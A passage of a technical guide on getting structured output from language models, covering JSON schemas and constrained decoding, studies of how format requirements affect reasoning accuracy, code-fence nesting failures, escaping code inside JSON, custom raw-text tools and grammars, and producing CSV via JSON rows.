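6. Check the values against the source where a mistake would be costly.

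The fourth check has to come before the fifth, because a standard validator would reject "Conversation Topic 3".

### Greetings inside a text field

A schema can't remove a model's habit of writing greetings. It can only limit where the model writes them. Suppose a program asks for a summary of an article and gets this:

    {"summary": "Here is a summary of the article: Oslo plans to
    build a new tram line. Let me know if you'd like more detail!"}

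The example breaks the line to fit the page, but the real string would be on one line. It parses and conforms to a schema that requires a text field called "summary". But the field still contains the preamble and closing remark, so a website that displays it will show them to readers.

The mask doesn't prevent preambles or code fences inside string values, because a string can contain almost anything. It blocks "Here" at the start of the reply but allows it after `{"summary": "`, where nearly all other tokens are also legal and the model's own probabilities determine what comes next. Backticks are ordinary characters inside a JSON string, so a model can put a complete code fence in a text field without breaking the schema.

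Fields with fewer possible values leave less room for conversational text. A number, a date or a choice from a fixed list can't contain a greeting. One of Anthropic's examples, a request for help with a trip to Paris, uses a schema with a text field called "summary" and a list of text items called "next_steps". An offer of more help could appear at the end of the summary or as an extra item in the list.

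For text fields, the developer has to rely on instructions again, and can use the field's description to tell the model to start with the first fact and leave out any introduction or offer of help. JSON Schema can also require text to match a pattern, and `^(?!Here is)` would forbid opening with "Here is". But the pattern uses lookahead, which Anthropic doesn't support, and the model could write "Below is" instead. A program can search finished fields for common openings and flag them for review. Deleting them automatically is riskier, because an article's summary might legitimately begin with "Here".

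## What format constraints do to the correctness of answers

Many models do worse on reasoning problems when the prompt asks for JSON. Most of the loss comes from the request itself, or from a format that leaves no room to reason before answering. Blocking tokens that would break the format has a smaller effect, which can help or hurt. Several newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy.

### The case against JSON

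*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of the tasks required reasoning: GSM8K (arithmetic problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking who holds what after a series of swaps). The other four were classification tasks, such as DDXPlus, in which the model picks one of 49 diagnoses for a patient.

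They compared ordinary text with a prompt that asked for a JSON object containing the reasoning and the answer, and with JSON mode. They averaged each score over several wordings of the prompt. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
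| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. They also found that JSON mode often helped with classification, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers. Llama was an exception to the reasoning result on GSM8K, where it scored 16 points higher in JSON mode than with the looser request.

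Broken JSON explains some of the lost accuracy, but not all. Llama scored 42 points lower on Last Letter with JSON than with text, although only 0.15% of its JSON replies failed to parse. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and in that case 60% of the replies had parsing errors. When the prompt asked for JSON without a schema, Claude scored 87.0%.

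A later test in the same paper used GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs. Compared with text, the model's score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 82.9% to 81.8% on Shuffled Objects, but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter. If enforcement itself caused the collapse in the table, it should have lowered the scores more here.

### The rebuttal

The company .txt, which makes the Outlines library, published a reply on November 20, 2024. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and got slightly better results with constrained decoding on each:

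| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt mainly objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for text and JSON mode. The text prompt described the expected format. One of the recorded JSON-mode prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. A model could hardly do well with that prompt, however its output was decoded.

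Tam and colleagues also helped the text replies by using Claude 3 Haiku to extract their final answers. In one set of recorded Last Letter replies, a strict search pattern found the right answer 35% of the time, Claude 57%, and a handful of more flexible patterns 61%. A program with a stricter extractor would have got far fewer right answers from the text replies.

Kurt showed that a clear prompt removes Llama's large loss. The evidence that constraints improve accuracy is weaker. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so a four-point gain is six questions and could easily be chance. Kurt's schema also allowed only four capital letters as the answer, which rules out some wrong answers as well as bad formatting. .txt has an obvious interest in the result, although it published the code.

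Kurt retested only one of the five models. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) found the rebuttal compelling for Llama 3 8B but did not accept that structured outputs are always harmless. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues later found more faults in the original prompts (*Thinking Before Constraining*, 2026). Two versions of the Shuffled Objects prompt told the model to pick one of "four" choices but listed seven, and some of the example questions for that task came from an unrelated test about stereotypes.

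Tam and colleagues showed that a poorly specified request for JSON can severely reduce a model's accuracy, but not that constrained decoding caused the drop.

### Why the order of the fields matters

Tam and colleagues found one cause themselves. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 reply on Last Letter put the answer before the reason. Most programs would treat these two objects as the same:

    {"answer": "NRDN", "reason": "Ian ends in N, Peter in R, ..."}
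    {"reason": "Ian ends in N, Peter in R, ...", "answer": "NRDN"}

The two objects are very different for the model, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. In the first, the model has to produce all four letters at once, and the explanation that follows can't change them. In the second, it finds the letters one by one and then copies them into the answer.

A schema with only an answer field removes the written reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits what a model can compute. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work per token, and a yes-or-no answer is a single token. The paper's example is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such model can solve every case if it must answer immediately, but a model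 that can first write out enough intermediate steps can. The proof covers only grammars with a finite set of possible replies, so it doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field.

Banerjee and colleagues' experiments show how much of the loss comes from the missing reasoning. They gave nine models maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, in which the answer is a formula. The constraint did not harm direct answers, on which the models averaged 27.0% without it and 28.3% with it. The models did better when they could reason freely first, averaging 31.6% without a constraint.

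### How blocking tokens can favour a wrong value

Blocking tokens one at a time can also change *which* valid answer a model gives. Suppose a schema allows only two cities, "NYC" and "New Delhi", the source text is about New York, and the prompt doesn't list the allowed values. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, because "New York" is the usual name, and gives "NYC" 0.1. After "New", only 1% of its continuations are valid, since nearly all of them begin with "York". After "NYC", 90% are valid. The numbers are made up, but the effect is real:

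| First token | Probability | Valid continuations | Probability of a valid reply | Share with token blocking | Share of the model's own valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `New` | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| `NYC` | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Both tokens are legal at the first step, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. If the server picks "New", the only legal next token is "Delhi", and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. Nine times out of ten, the program receives "New Delhi", which parses and matches the schema but is the wrong value.

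Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the right target as the model's own distribution with the invalid replies removed. To reach it, the server would have to choose each token t with probability

    Q(t) = P(t) × c(t) / Σ P(u) × c(u)

where P(t) is the model's probability for the token, the sum covers every possible token u, and c(t) is the chance that the model, left alone after t, would finish with a valid reply. For "New", this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.090), or about 9%. Ordinary token blocking in effect sets c(t) to 1 whenever at least one valid continuation exists, however unlikely. Calculating c(t) exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible ending.

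Park and colleagues showed with Mixtral 8x7B that a format constraint can make answers less accurate. When they asked for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, about 90% of the replies did. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five digits beginning with 1, and the share fell to 30%, because any reply that started with 0 had to be 00000.

A program can get the right proportions by sampling without a constraint and discarding invalid replies. In the city example, though, only 9.9% of replies are valid, so it would need about ten attempts on average. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records how much probability led to invalid text in earlier samples and lowers the weight of those paths. It approaches the right distribution over many samples, but its first reply is no better than one from ordinary blocking. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp took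 about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full SQL grammar, while the paper's own method, which trains a small correction model in advance, took three to four seconds. For a short list of allowed values, putting the list in the prompt is much simpler and should make "NYC" more likely from the start.

In a later paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved a result that at first seems to conflict with this. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, blocking tokens can't lower the probability of a correct answer that the grammar allows. The probability of a valid answer y becomes

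    P_constrained(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the legal tokens at one step. No Z is greater than 1, so the result is never smaller than P(y). In the city example, "NYC" rises from 0.09 to 0.10 while "New Delhi" rises from 0.009 to 0.90. Both valid replies become more likely, but the wrong one gains far more.

The two results use different comparisons. Park and colleagues compare constrained output with the model's own valid replies, while Nguyen and colleagues compare it with all unconstrained replies and count as wrong any that the program can't use. The second comparison suits a strict parser. A program that could recognise "New York" as another name for NYC would do much better without the constraint.

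### How much newer models lose

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. When a reply didn't parse, they tried to recover the answer in other ways, so the scores reflect the quality of the answers more than their format. These are the averages for the six open-weight models with JSON:

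| Condition | Valid JSON | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt requests JSON | 65.0% | 56.4% |
| Prompt requests JSON, decoder enforces it | 96.2% | 54.3% |

Requesting JSON lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 2.1. But a program with a strict parser would still benefit from enforcement. If valid and invalid replies are equally accurate, about 37% of replies are both parseable and correct without enforcement, and about 52% are with it.

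The format request seems to make answers less correct by changing how much the models write. Across the formats tested, 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, in either direction. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt didn't close the gap. Model size may matter too. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that formatting takes up a larger part of a small model's capacity. Lee and colleagues found a larger loss in the smaller model in both the Qwen3 and OLMo families.

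The newer commercial models did much better. The table shows how each model's score changed, in percentage points, when it had to write JSON with enforcement on and its hidden reasoning off:

| Model | Science | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −1.5 | +0.7 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.0 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.5 | +4.7 | +7.6 |

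Lee and colleagues can't tell whether these companies trained their models for structured output or the models are better overall. One result suggests training is the reason. GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points when the API enforced an XML format, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. OpenAI may have trained it mainly on JSON. The study tested only small, inexpensive models, not the strongest ones of late 2026.

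In their October paper, Nguyen and colleagues reported that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format, across open models from three companies and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. They counted an answer that their program couldn't extract as wrong, so this result is compatible with the small loss that Lee and colleagues found. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly eight letters. A developer who knows that an answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999 should therefore put that restriction in the schema, if the API supports it.

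Even when a grammar enforces the format, the prompt still has to describe it. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of an enforced grammar and a prompt with no format instructions because it produced incoherent text. The same problem may help explain the low scores that Galeone and colleagues reported for constrained output.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The easiest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field and check that the server keeps them in that order. This avoids the worst failures, but it doesn't always match the accuracy of reasoning without a required format. The open models lost accuracy with Lee and colleagues' formats even though those formats included a section for reasoning.

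The October paper by Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with free reasoning followed by a second call that only formats the answer. Both versions enforced the schema. These are the scores on Last Letter:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then a formatting call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 73.5% |
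| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 71.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.0% | 91.6% |

The second call scored higher with five of the six models, but a larger model, Qwen3 32B, did the formatting and could have corrected some mistakes. The JSON scores for the two largest Qwen3.5 models also varied widely with the wording of the prompt, with standard deviations of 27 and 28 points.

Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit when they asked each question without mentioning a format and then made a second call to convert the reply. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The method works with any hosted API but roughly doubles the number of tokens. The second call should also enforce a schema, or the formatting model can add its own preamble or code fence.

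Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, needs only one call. The prompt tells the model to put its formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`. The server lets the model write freely until the first marker appears, enforces the grammar until the second, and then lifts the constraint. Across the nine models on GSM-Symbolic, CRANE scored 36.7% on average, compared with 31.6% for unconstrained reasoning. CRANE can't guarantee a valid answer, because the model may never write the opening marker. On average, 94% of the formulas were valid.

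In-Writing, the method in *Thinking Before Constraining*, deals with that weakness by having the server start enforcing the schema, instead of stopping, when the model produces the token that normally ends the reply. Nguyen and colleagues report that every reply then contained valid output and that the method added 5 to 20 tokens. With Llama 3 8B, In-Writing scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 39.2% on Shuffled Objects, compared with 74.7% and 27.0% for a separate formatting call.

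An earlier version also switched to the schema whenever the model wrote an opening brace. Braces are common in mathematical notation, so the server sometimes cut the reasoning short, and performance on GSM8K was more than 30% worse. The researchers also claim gains of up to 32% over CRANE, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They graded their own method's formulas by hand and took CRANE's scores from the CRANE paper, which used an automatic solver.

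Both methods need control over how the server chooses tokens, so they mainly suit models that developers host themselves. They also leave the reasoning before the payload as a very long preamble, so the program should parse only the part that the server constrained.

### What hidden reasoning changes

When a model reasons in a separate block and the server enforces the schema only on the visible reply, the model finishes most of its reasoning before it writes the opening brace. Even a schema with a single answer field then doesn't force the model to answer before reasoning.

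Lee and colleagues tested this by turning hidden reasoning on. Without it, Qwen3 8B's formatted replies had scored lower than free text by 5 points in science, 8 in maths and 11 on the logic puzzles, averaged across formats. When both formatted and free-text replies used hidden reasoning, the formatted ones scored 1 to 2 points higher. The format had little influence on the reasoning. Words about formatting appeared in at most 3% of its sentences, and harder questions led to longer reasoning whether or not the prompt asked for JSON.

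Hidden reasoning is less predictable than a second call. Across all 72 combinations for the open models, it improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It didn't improve writing quality when the prompt asked for LaTeX. Code inside JSON has other problems too (see "Returning code and CSV").

A developer who uses hidden reasoning can usually leave the reasoning field out of the schema, which may also avoid some refusals with Claude. When hidden reasoning is off, field order matters as much as before. On a self-hosted server, a grammar that applies from the first token would block the reasoning, so its starting point is worth checking.

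### Wrong values in valid JSON

Most programs that need JSON extract facts from text rather than solve maths problems. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 workplace emails, such as sick-leave notices and requests to borrow equipment. GPT-4o wrote the emails from known data, and the researchers checked them by hand, so each email contained everything a model needed.

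The table adds up the results across models for three ways of supplying the schema. One reply can contain several errors:

| Schema supplied in | Fully correct replies | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Replies with no usable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| The API setting | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

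Using the API setting along with the prompt almost eliminated unusable replies, many of which came from the small Phi-3 models, but slightly fewer replies were fully correct. Only about a third of all replies were fully correct in either case. Using the API setting alone gave fewer correct replies, which is another reason to describe the schema in the prompt.

GPT-4o, one of the two best models in the test, got every value right in about 52% of emails with only the schema in the prompt and about 44% when the API setting was added. At least one value was wrong in 96% to 98% of its imperfect replies, and it never left out a field when the schema was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 14B's fully correct replies also fell, from 433 to 364, when the API setting was added. The smallest DeepSeek model improved, from 790 imperfect replies to 605, because it had often left out required fields with the prompt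 alone.

A person might judge the models less harshly than these figures do, because any difference in the text of a value counts as an error. When Tenckhoff and colleagues gave partial credit for similar text, GPT-4o scored 0.96 out of 1. The objects contained 6.4 values on average, so if errors were independent, a model that got 52% of the objects fully right would have got about 90% of the individual values exactly right.

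*ExtractBench* judges each kind of field differently. An identifier must match exactly, a quantity can differ slightly, and a name can take another form with the same meaning. *ExtractBench* also distinguishes missing values from invented ones, which matters because a program can detect a gap more easily than a plausible invention.

The reference answers may be wrong too. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found major errors in the reference answers of every structured-output dataset it examined, and introduced four new datasets with checked answers. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. To find the error rate for a particular program, a developer needs a sample of its real inputs with answers checked by a person, and should score each field separately.

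## Returning code and CSV

JSON mode and structured outputs help much less with code and CSV than with JSON. A structured output can return a Python script only as a string inside an object, and that string can still contain a greeting or code fence. A JSON Schema can't describe a CSV file.

Developers have five main ways to get code or CSV from a model:

| Method | What the program does | Main weakness |
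|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Uses the whole reply as the file | A preamble or fence becomes part of the file |
| Fenced block | Extracts the block's contents | A fence inside the payload can end the block early |
| String inside JSON | Parses the JSON and reads one field | The model has to escape quotes, backslashes and line breaks |
| Raw-text tool | Reads the text that the model sent to the tool | Not every model supports it, and the text can still include a fence |
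| Custom grammar | Reads text that the server forced to fit the grammar | Somebody has to write the grammar, and the API may reject a complex one |

Asking for raw text is the simplest approach, but it depends entirely on the model following an instruction. A new model version can break it, as happened in 2023 when a new version of GPT-4 put fences around its code. A program that expects Python can at least run the standard function `ast.parse` on the reply, which checks the syntax without running the code and so catches fences and nearly all prose.

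### How a code fence closes

A prompt can ask for a fenced block, which models already tend to produce. In CommonMark, a specification of Markdown, the closing fence must use the same character as the opening one, be at least as long, and have nothing after it except spaces or tabs. If there is no closing fence, the block continues to the end of the document.

Most source code never contains a bare line of backticks, so these rules rarely matter for it. Markdown files often do. Suppose a program asks for a README file and the model writes this, with line numbers added:

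    1  ```markdown
    2  # Greeter
    3  ```python
    4  print("Hello")
    5  ```
    6  Run the script with Python 3.
    7  ```

Line 7 is supposed to close the block that line 1 opens. Line 3 has a language tag, so it can't close the block and counts as ordinary text inside it. Line 5 is bare and has three backticks, so it closes the outer block. Line 6 is then outside the file, and line 7 opens a new, empty block. An extractor that follows the specification returns lines 2 to 4 and loses the rest without an error.

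With four backticks on lines 1 and 7, line 5 would be too short to close the outer block and the whole file would survive. The extractor has to respect the length too. This Python pattern does so for backtick fences that aren't indented, if the program turns on the MULTILINE and DOTALL options:

    r"^(`{3,})[^`\n]*\n(.*?)^\1`*[ \t]*$"

The first pair of parentheses captures the opening backticks, and `\1` requires at least as many at the end. A pattern that stopped at the next three backticks would cut short any file that contains three backticks itself, even if the model had correctly used a longer fence.

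Indentation sometimes keeps a fence inside the returned code from ending the block early. A closing fence can have at most three spaces before it, and a fence in the docstring of an ordinary Python function usually has four.

### How often models break their own fences

*LatentMD*, published in September 2026, tests this mistake with 4,179 prompts and nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the 2,160 prompts in its main grid asks for a Markdown document with at least one code example. Each pairs one of three instructions about an outer fence with one of four arrangements of the examples, and the grid covers 12 languages and formats.

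In 38.0% of the main-grid replies, the content was right but a fence was broken. The benchmark counts content as right if it has the headings, a code block in the correct language and the expected number of examples, but it doesn't run the code. It counts a fence as broken if the fences don't balance or if the outer fence isn't longer than a run of the same character inside it.

The results depend heavily on whether the model wraps its whole answer:

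| Instruction about an outer fence | Wrapped the whole reply | Fence failures |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not wrap" | 19.0% | 8.1% of the replies that obeyed |
| None | 36.9% | 36.9% of replies, counting only those with the right content |
| Wrap the whole reply | Required | 95.5% of replies |

The two figures of 36.9% match by coincidence, although the groups overlap. With no instruction, 85.8% of the wrapped replies had the right content and a broken fence, compared with 8.3% of the unwrapped ones. The rate differed widely between models and was zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

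Advice in the prompt reduced failures, but not by enough. Telling models to use at least four backticks for the outermost fence cut the failure rate from 96% to 65%. A general rule that outer fences must be longer than inner ones cut it by 23 percentage points, and an example of correct nesting cut it by 8. Failure rates barely changed for two mid-sized models under any of these prompts, but fell below 10% for some of the larger models with the four-backtick advice. A four-backtick fence also fails if the payload itself contains a run of four.

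The difficulty arises because the same symbol opens and closes a block. When *LatentMD* had models use tildes for the outer fence, the share of replies with correct fences rose from 7.2% to 37.0%. Python's triple quotation marks cause a similar problem. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never produced valid Python when asked for a function whose documentation mentions these marks, because the marks ended the documentation string early.

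JSON, the control, uses different characters to open and close an object, and every JSON reply parsed at every depth of nesting. But the control tested nested braces, not code inside strings, and the benchmark extracted the JSON from its code block before parsing it.

*LatentMD* also ran the replies through four Markdown renderers and an extractor built on a full Markdown parser. When the fences balanced but the outer one was too short, 94% of the replies displayed with visible errors, and the results were almost identical across the renderers. The extractor failed to recover the intended code from 99.8% of these replies, while it failed on 1.0% of plain documents with correct fences. The file it extracted from Claude Opus 4.5's slide presentation stopped inside a code example on the second slide, so the user would have got about half of the slides.

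### Newer models and real requests

The benchmark deliberately favours nested fences, and the model is told to wrap its reply in a third of the main grid. The 38.0% therefore doesn't estimate how often fences break in practice. For a more realistic figure, *LatentMD* took 248 requests for Markdown documents from public logs of chatbot conversations. Across 16 models, 1.97% of the replies had a broken fence. The rate was 17.5% when the model had wrapped its whole reply and 0.77% when it hadn't.

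These are the results for the seven newer models:

| Model | Failed when told to wrap | Wrapped unasked, benchmark | Wrapped unasked, real requests | Failed, real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.6% | 0.6% | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.7% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 96.0% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
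| GLM-4.7 | 98.0% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Most of these models improved by wrapping less often, not by choosing better fences. Claude Sonnet 5 is the exception, but it seems to have learned little beyond the most common case. It chose a long enough outer fence 86.1% of the time when told in the prompt that the contents had runs of three backticks, but only 6.2% of the time when told they had runs of four.

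These failures should be rarer when a program asks for one Python function, which seldom contains a fence, than when it asks for documentation, prompts or README files, which are more likely to contain one. The program can avoid the problem by asking for distinct start and end markers that are unlikely to appear in the file. However, in another benchmark, *StructEval*, the small model Phi-3 Mini often added a stray character to the closing marker.

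### Code inside a JSON string

A JSON field for code removes the question of where the payload ends, but the model has to escape the code as it writes. Take this function:

    def greet():
        print("Hello\n")

As a JSON string, it becomes:

    {"code": "def greet():\n    print(\"Hello\\n\")\n"}

In a JSON string, each line break in the code becomes `\n` and each quotation mark gets a backslash. A `\n` already in the code needs a second backslash. If the model leaves that out, the JSON still parses, as can happen with LaTeX, but the parser puts a real line break in the middle of the Python string and Python reports a syntax error.

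A missing backslash before a quotation mark causes a more obvious failure. The content would be fine in *LatentMD*'s terms, but the JSON parser treats the quotation mark as the end of the string. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that had to put its keyboard input in a JSON field. When the model wrote a C program containing `fopen("model.bin", "rb")` without escaping the quotation marks, `json.loads` failed and the agent rejected the command. The paper's repair finds the quotation mark just before the next expected field name, treats it as the end of the string, and escapes all the earlier ones. The paper gives no success rate for this repair.

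The best-known measurement is Aider's *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024). Aider is an open-source coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, gave four models 133 Python exercises, five times each, with one attempt per exercise. In one condition, the model returned the whole file in a Markdown fence. In the other, it called a function with two text fields, one for an explanation and one for the code. Willison (2024), in a post with the same title, gives the average pass rates from Aider's chart:

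| Model | Markdown | JSON | Strict JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% | Not available |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% | Not available |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0% | 59.6% | Not available |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8% | 57.6% | 56.9% |

Claude's drop amounts to eight or nine exercises per run, and DeepSeek's to about 13. The May version of GPT-4o lost almost nothing. Strict enforcement didn't help the August version, which makes sense because a schema doesn't check the code inside a string.

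Aider prints one of the syntax errors. The code needed the word "There'll" inside a Python string that used single quotation marks:

| Text inside the JSON string | Result |
|---|---|
| `'There'll be'` | The JSON parses, but Python reports a syntax error |
| `'There\'ll be'` | The JSON parser reports an error, because JSON has no `\'` |
| `'There\\'ll be'` | Both parsers accept it |

GPT-4o wrote the first version. A Python programmer would naturally type the second, but a server that enforces valid JSON blocks it, which may push the model towards the first.

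Claude scored lower with JSON even though it made no syntax errors in either format, so escaping doesn't fully explain the gap. Aider suggests that the JSON format distracts the model from the problem, but the two conditions differed in more than format, since one used function calling and the other an ordinary reply.

Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, from 2023, had already found that complex formats made GPT models write worse code and follow the format less reliably. Direct replications with newer models are hard to find. The penalty for code may have shrunk, since several newer commercial models lose little accuracy on maths problems when they answer in JSON, but a source file contains far more characters that need escaping than a maths answer does.

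### A fence inside the string

The fence habit can also survive inside a JSON field:

    {"filename": "greet.py",
     "content": "```python\nprint(\"Hello\")\n```"}

A response can parse and conform to a schema with two text fields even when the Python code in its `content` field is wrapped in a code fence. A program that writes `content` to disk then produces a Python file with backticks on its first line. *LatentMD* lists a report of a similar bug in Microsoft's VS Code editor, where a file-creation tool wrapped the content in extra fences if the file contained Markdown code blocks.

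A program can safely remove a fence from the first and last lines of Python output, because a Python file can't begin with one. It needs more care with Markdown, where a file can begin and end with a code block.

### Tools that take raw text

A raw-text tool avoids the escaping. OpenAI introduced *custom tools* with GPT-5. The developer gives the tool a name and a description but no schema for its arguments:

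    {"type": "custom", "name": "run_python",
     "description": "Runs a Python script. Send only the code."}

The model then sends plain text to the tool. The API's response is still JSON, but the server's code reliably escapes the quotation marks after the model has finished. As with any function call, the model can still write a preamble in a separate message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends the feature for Python scripts, database queries, shell commands and configuration files. Microsoft also offers it on Azure.

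OpenAI adopted the method in Codex, its coding agent. Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`, which takes a description of the lines to change. The code change *freeform apply_patch tool (#2576)* moved GPT-5 from a JSON function to raw text to simplify escaping. It kept the JSON version for the open-weight gpt-oss models, which don't support custom tools. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Deletes Function-Style apply_patch* that Codex has since dropped the JSON version, because current models naturally write patches as text and one version is easier to maintain than two. This is evidence of what OpenAI prefers, but neither source reports how often each version failed.

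A custom tool without a grammar accepts any text, so the model can still put a fence around the code. The program should check the first line before running anything.

Models without such tools can still return raw text in a format the program can parse. Aider asks for a filename on its own line, followed by a fenced block with the file's contents. This works with any provider but has weak points. *LatentMD*'s nested fences are one, and *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) found another. DeepSeek V3.2 began a reply with "Let's start with App.js:", a stray tag from the end of its reasoning, and then the real filename, all on one line. Aider took the entire line as the filename and saved the code under that name, though it parsed the reply's other files correctly. The build failed because the app's configuration pointed to the usual App.js. A program that knows which files to expect can reject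 such a name before writing to disk.

### Binding the text to a grammar

OpenAI's custom tools also accept a grammar, which the server enforces token by token. The developer writes it as a regular expression (a pattern for text) or in a version of Lark, a notation for context-free grammars. A grammar can exclude a fence or preamble as long as no rule allows free text where one would appear.

On self-hosted models, engines such as XGrammar and llguidance can constrain the whole reply to a custom grammar, without a tool call. OpenAI uses llguidance for its custom tools. A participant in the forum thread *Custom Lark tool outputs are not guaranteed to conform to the CFG?* recommends testing a grammar offline with llguidance's Python package before sending it to the API.

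Grammars suit small languages much better than large ones. A developer might write a grammar that allows only database queries that begin with SELECT and use three named tables. A grammar for all of Python is much harder to write, partly because Python uses indentation to show where a block ends, and a context-free grammar can't easily compare the indentation of different lines. Even a perfect grammar would accept a program that uses an undefined variable or gives the wrong answer.

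OpenAI warns that the API may reject a grammar that is too complex. A badly designed grammar can also make the model produce text it would rarely write otherwise. The output may be very long or repetitive, or it may follow the grammar but be wrong. OpenAI suggests tightening the grammar, describing it in the prompt with examples, and trying a higher reasoning setting.

The prompt and the grammar also have to agree. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tool's description specifies a time in 24-hour format, but the pattern allows only hours from 1 to 12 followed by AM or PM. The model has to follow the pattern even when the description conflicts with it.

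### CSV from JSON rows

For CSV, the safest method is usually not to ask for CSV. The model returns the rows as JSON, with a schema if the API supports one, and the program writes the file:

    {"rows": [
      {"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"},
      {"city": "Washington, D.C.", "country": "United States"}
    ]}

In Python, the conversion takes a few lines:

    import csv, json

    rows = json.loads(reply)["rows"]
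    with open("cities.csv", "w", newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        writer = csv.DictWriter(f, fieldnames=["city", "country"])
        writer.writeheader()
        writer.writerows(rows)

The file then contains:

    city,country
    Oslo,Norway
    "Washington, D.C.",United States

Python's csv module puts quotation marks around values that contain commas, such as "Washington, D.C." A model writing CSV directly might omit them. `DictWriter` raises an error if a row has an unknown field, but by default it fills a missing field with an empty cell, so the schema should require every field.

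With this method, most failures that would go unnoticed in raw CSV cause a JSON parsing error instead. If the reply reaches its length limit halfway through a row, `json.loads` raises an error. In raw CSV, the same cutoff could leave `Lima,Pe` as the last line, which is a valid row with the wrong country.

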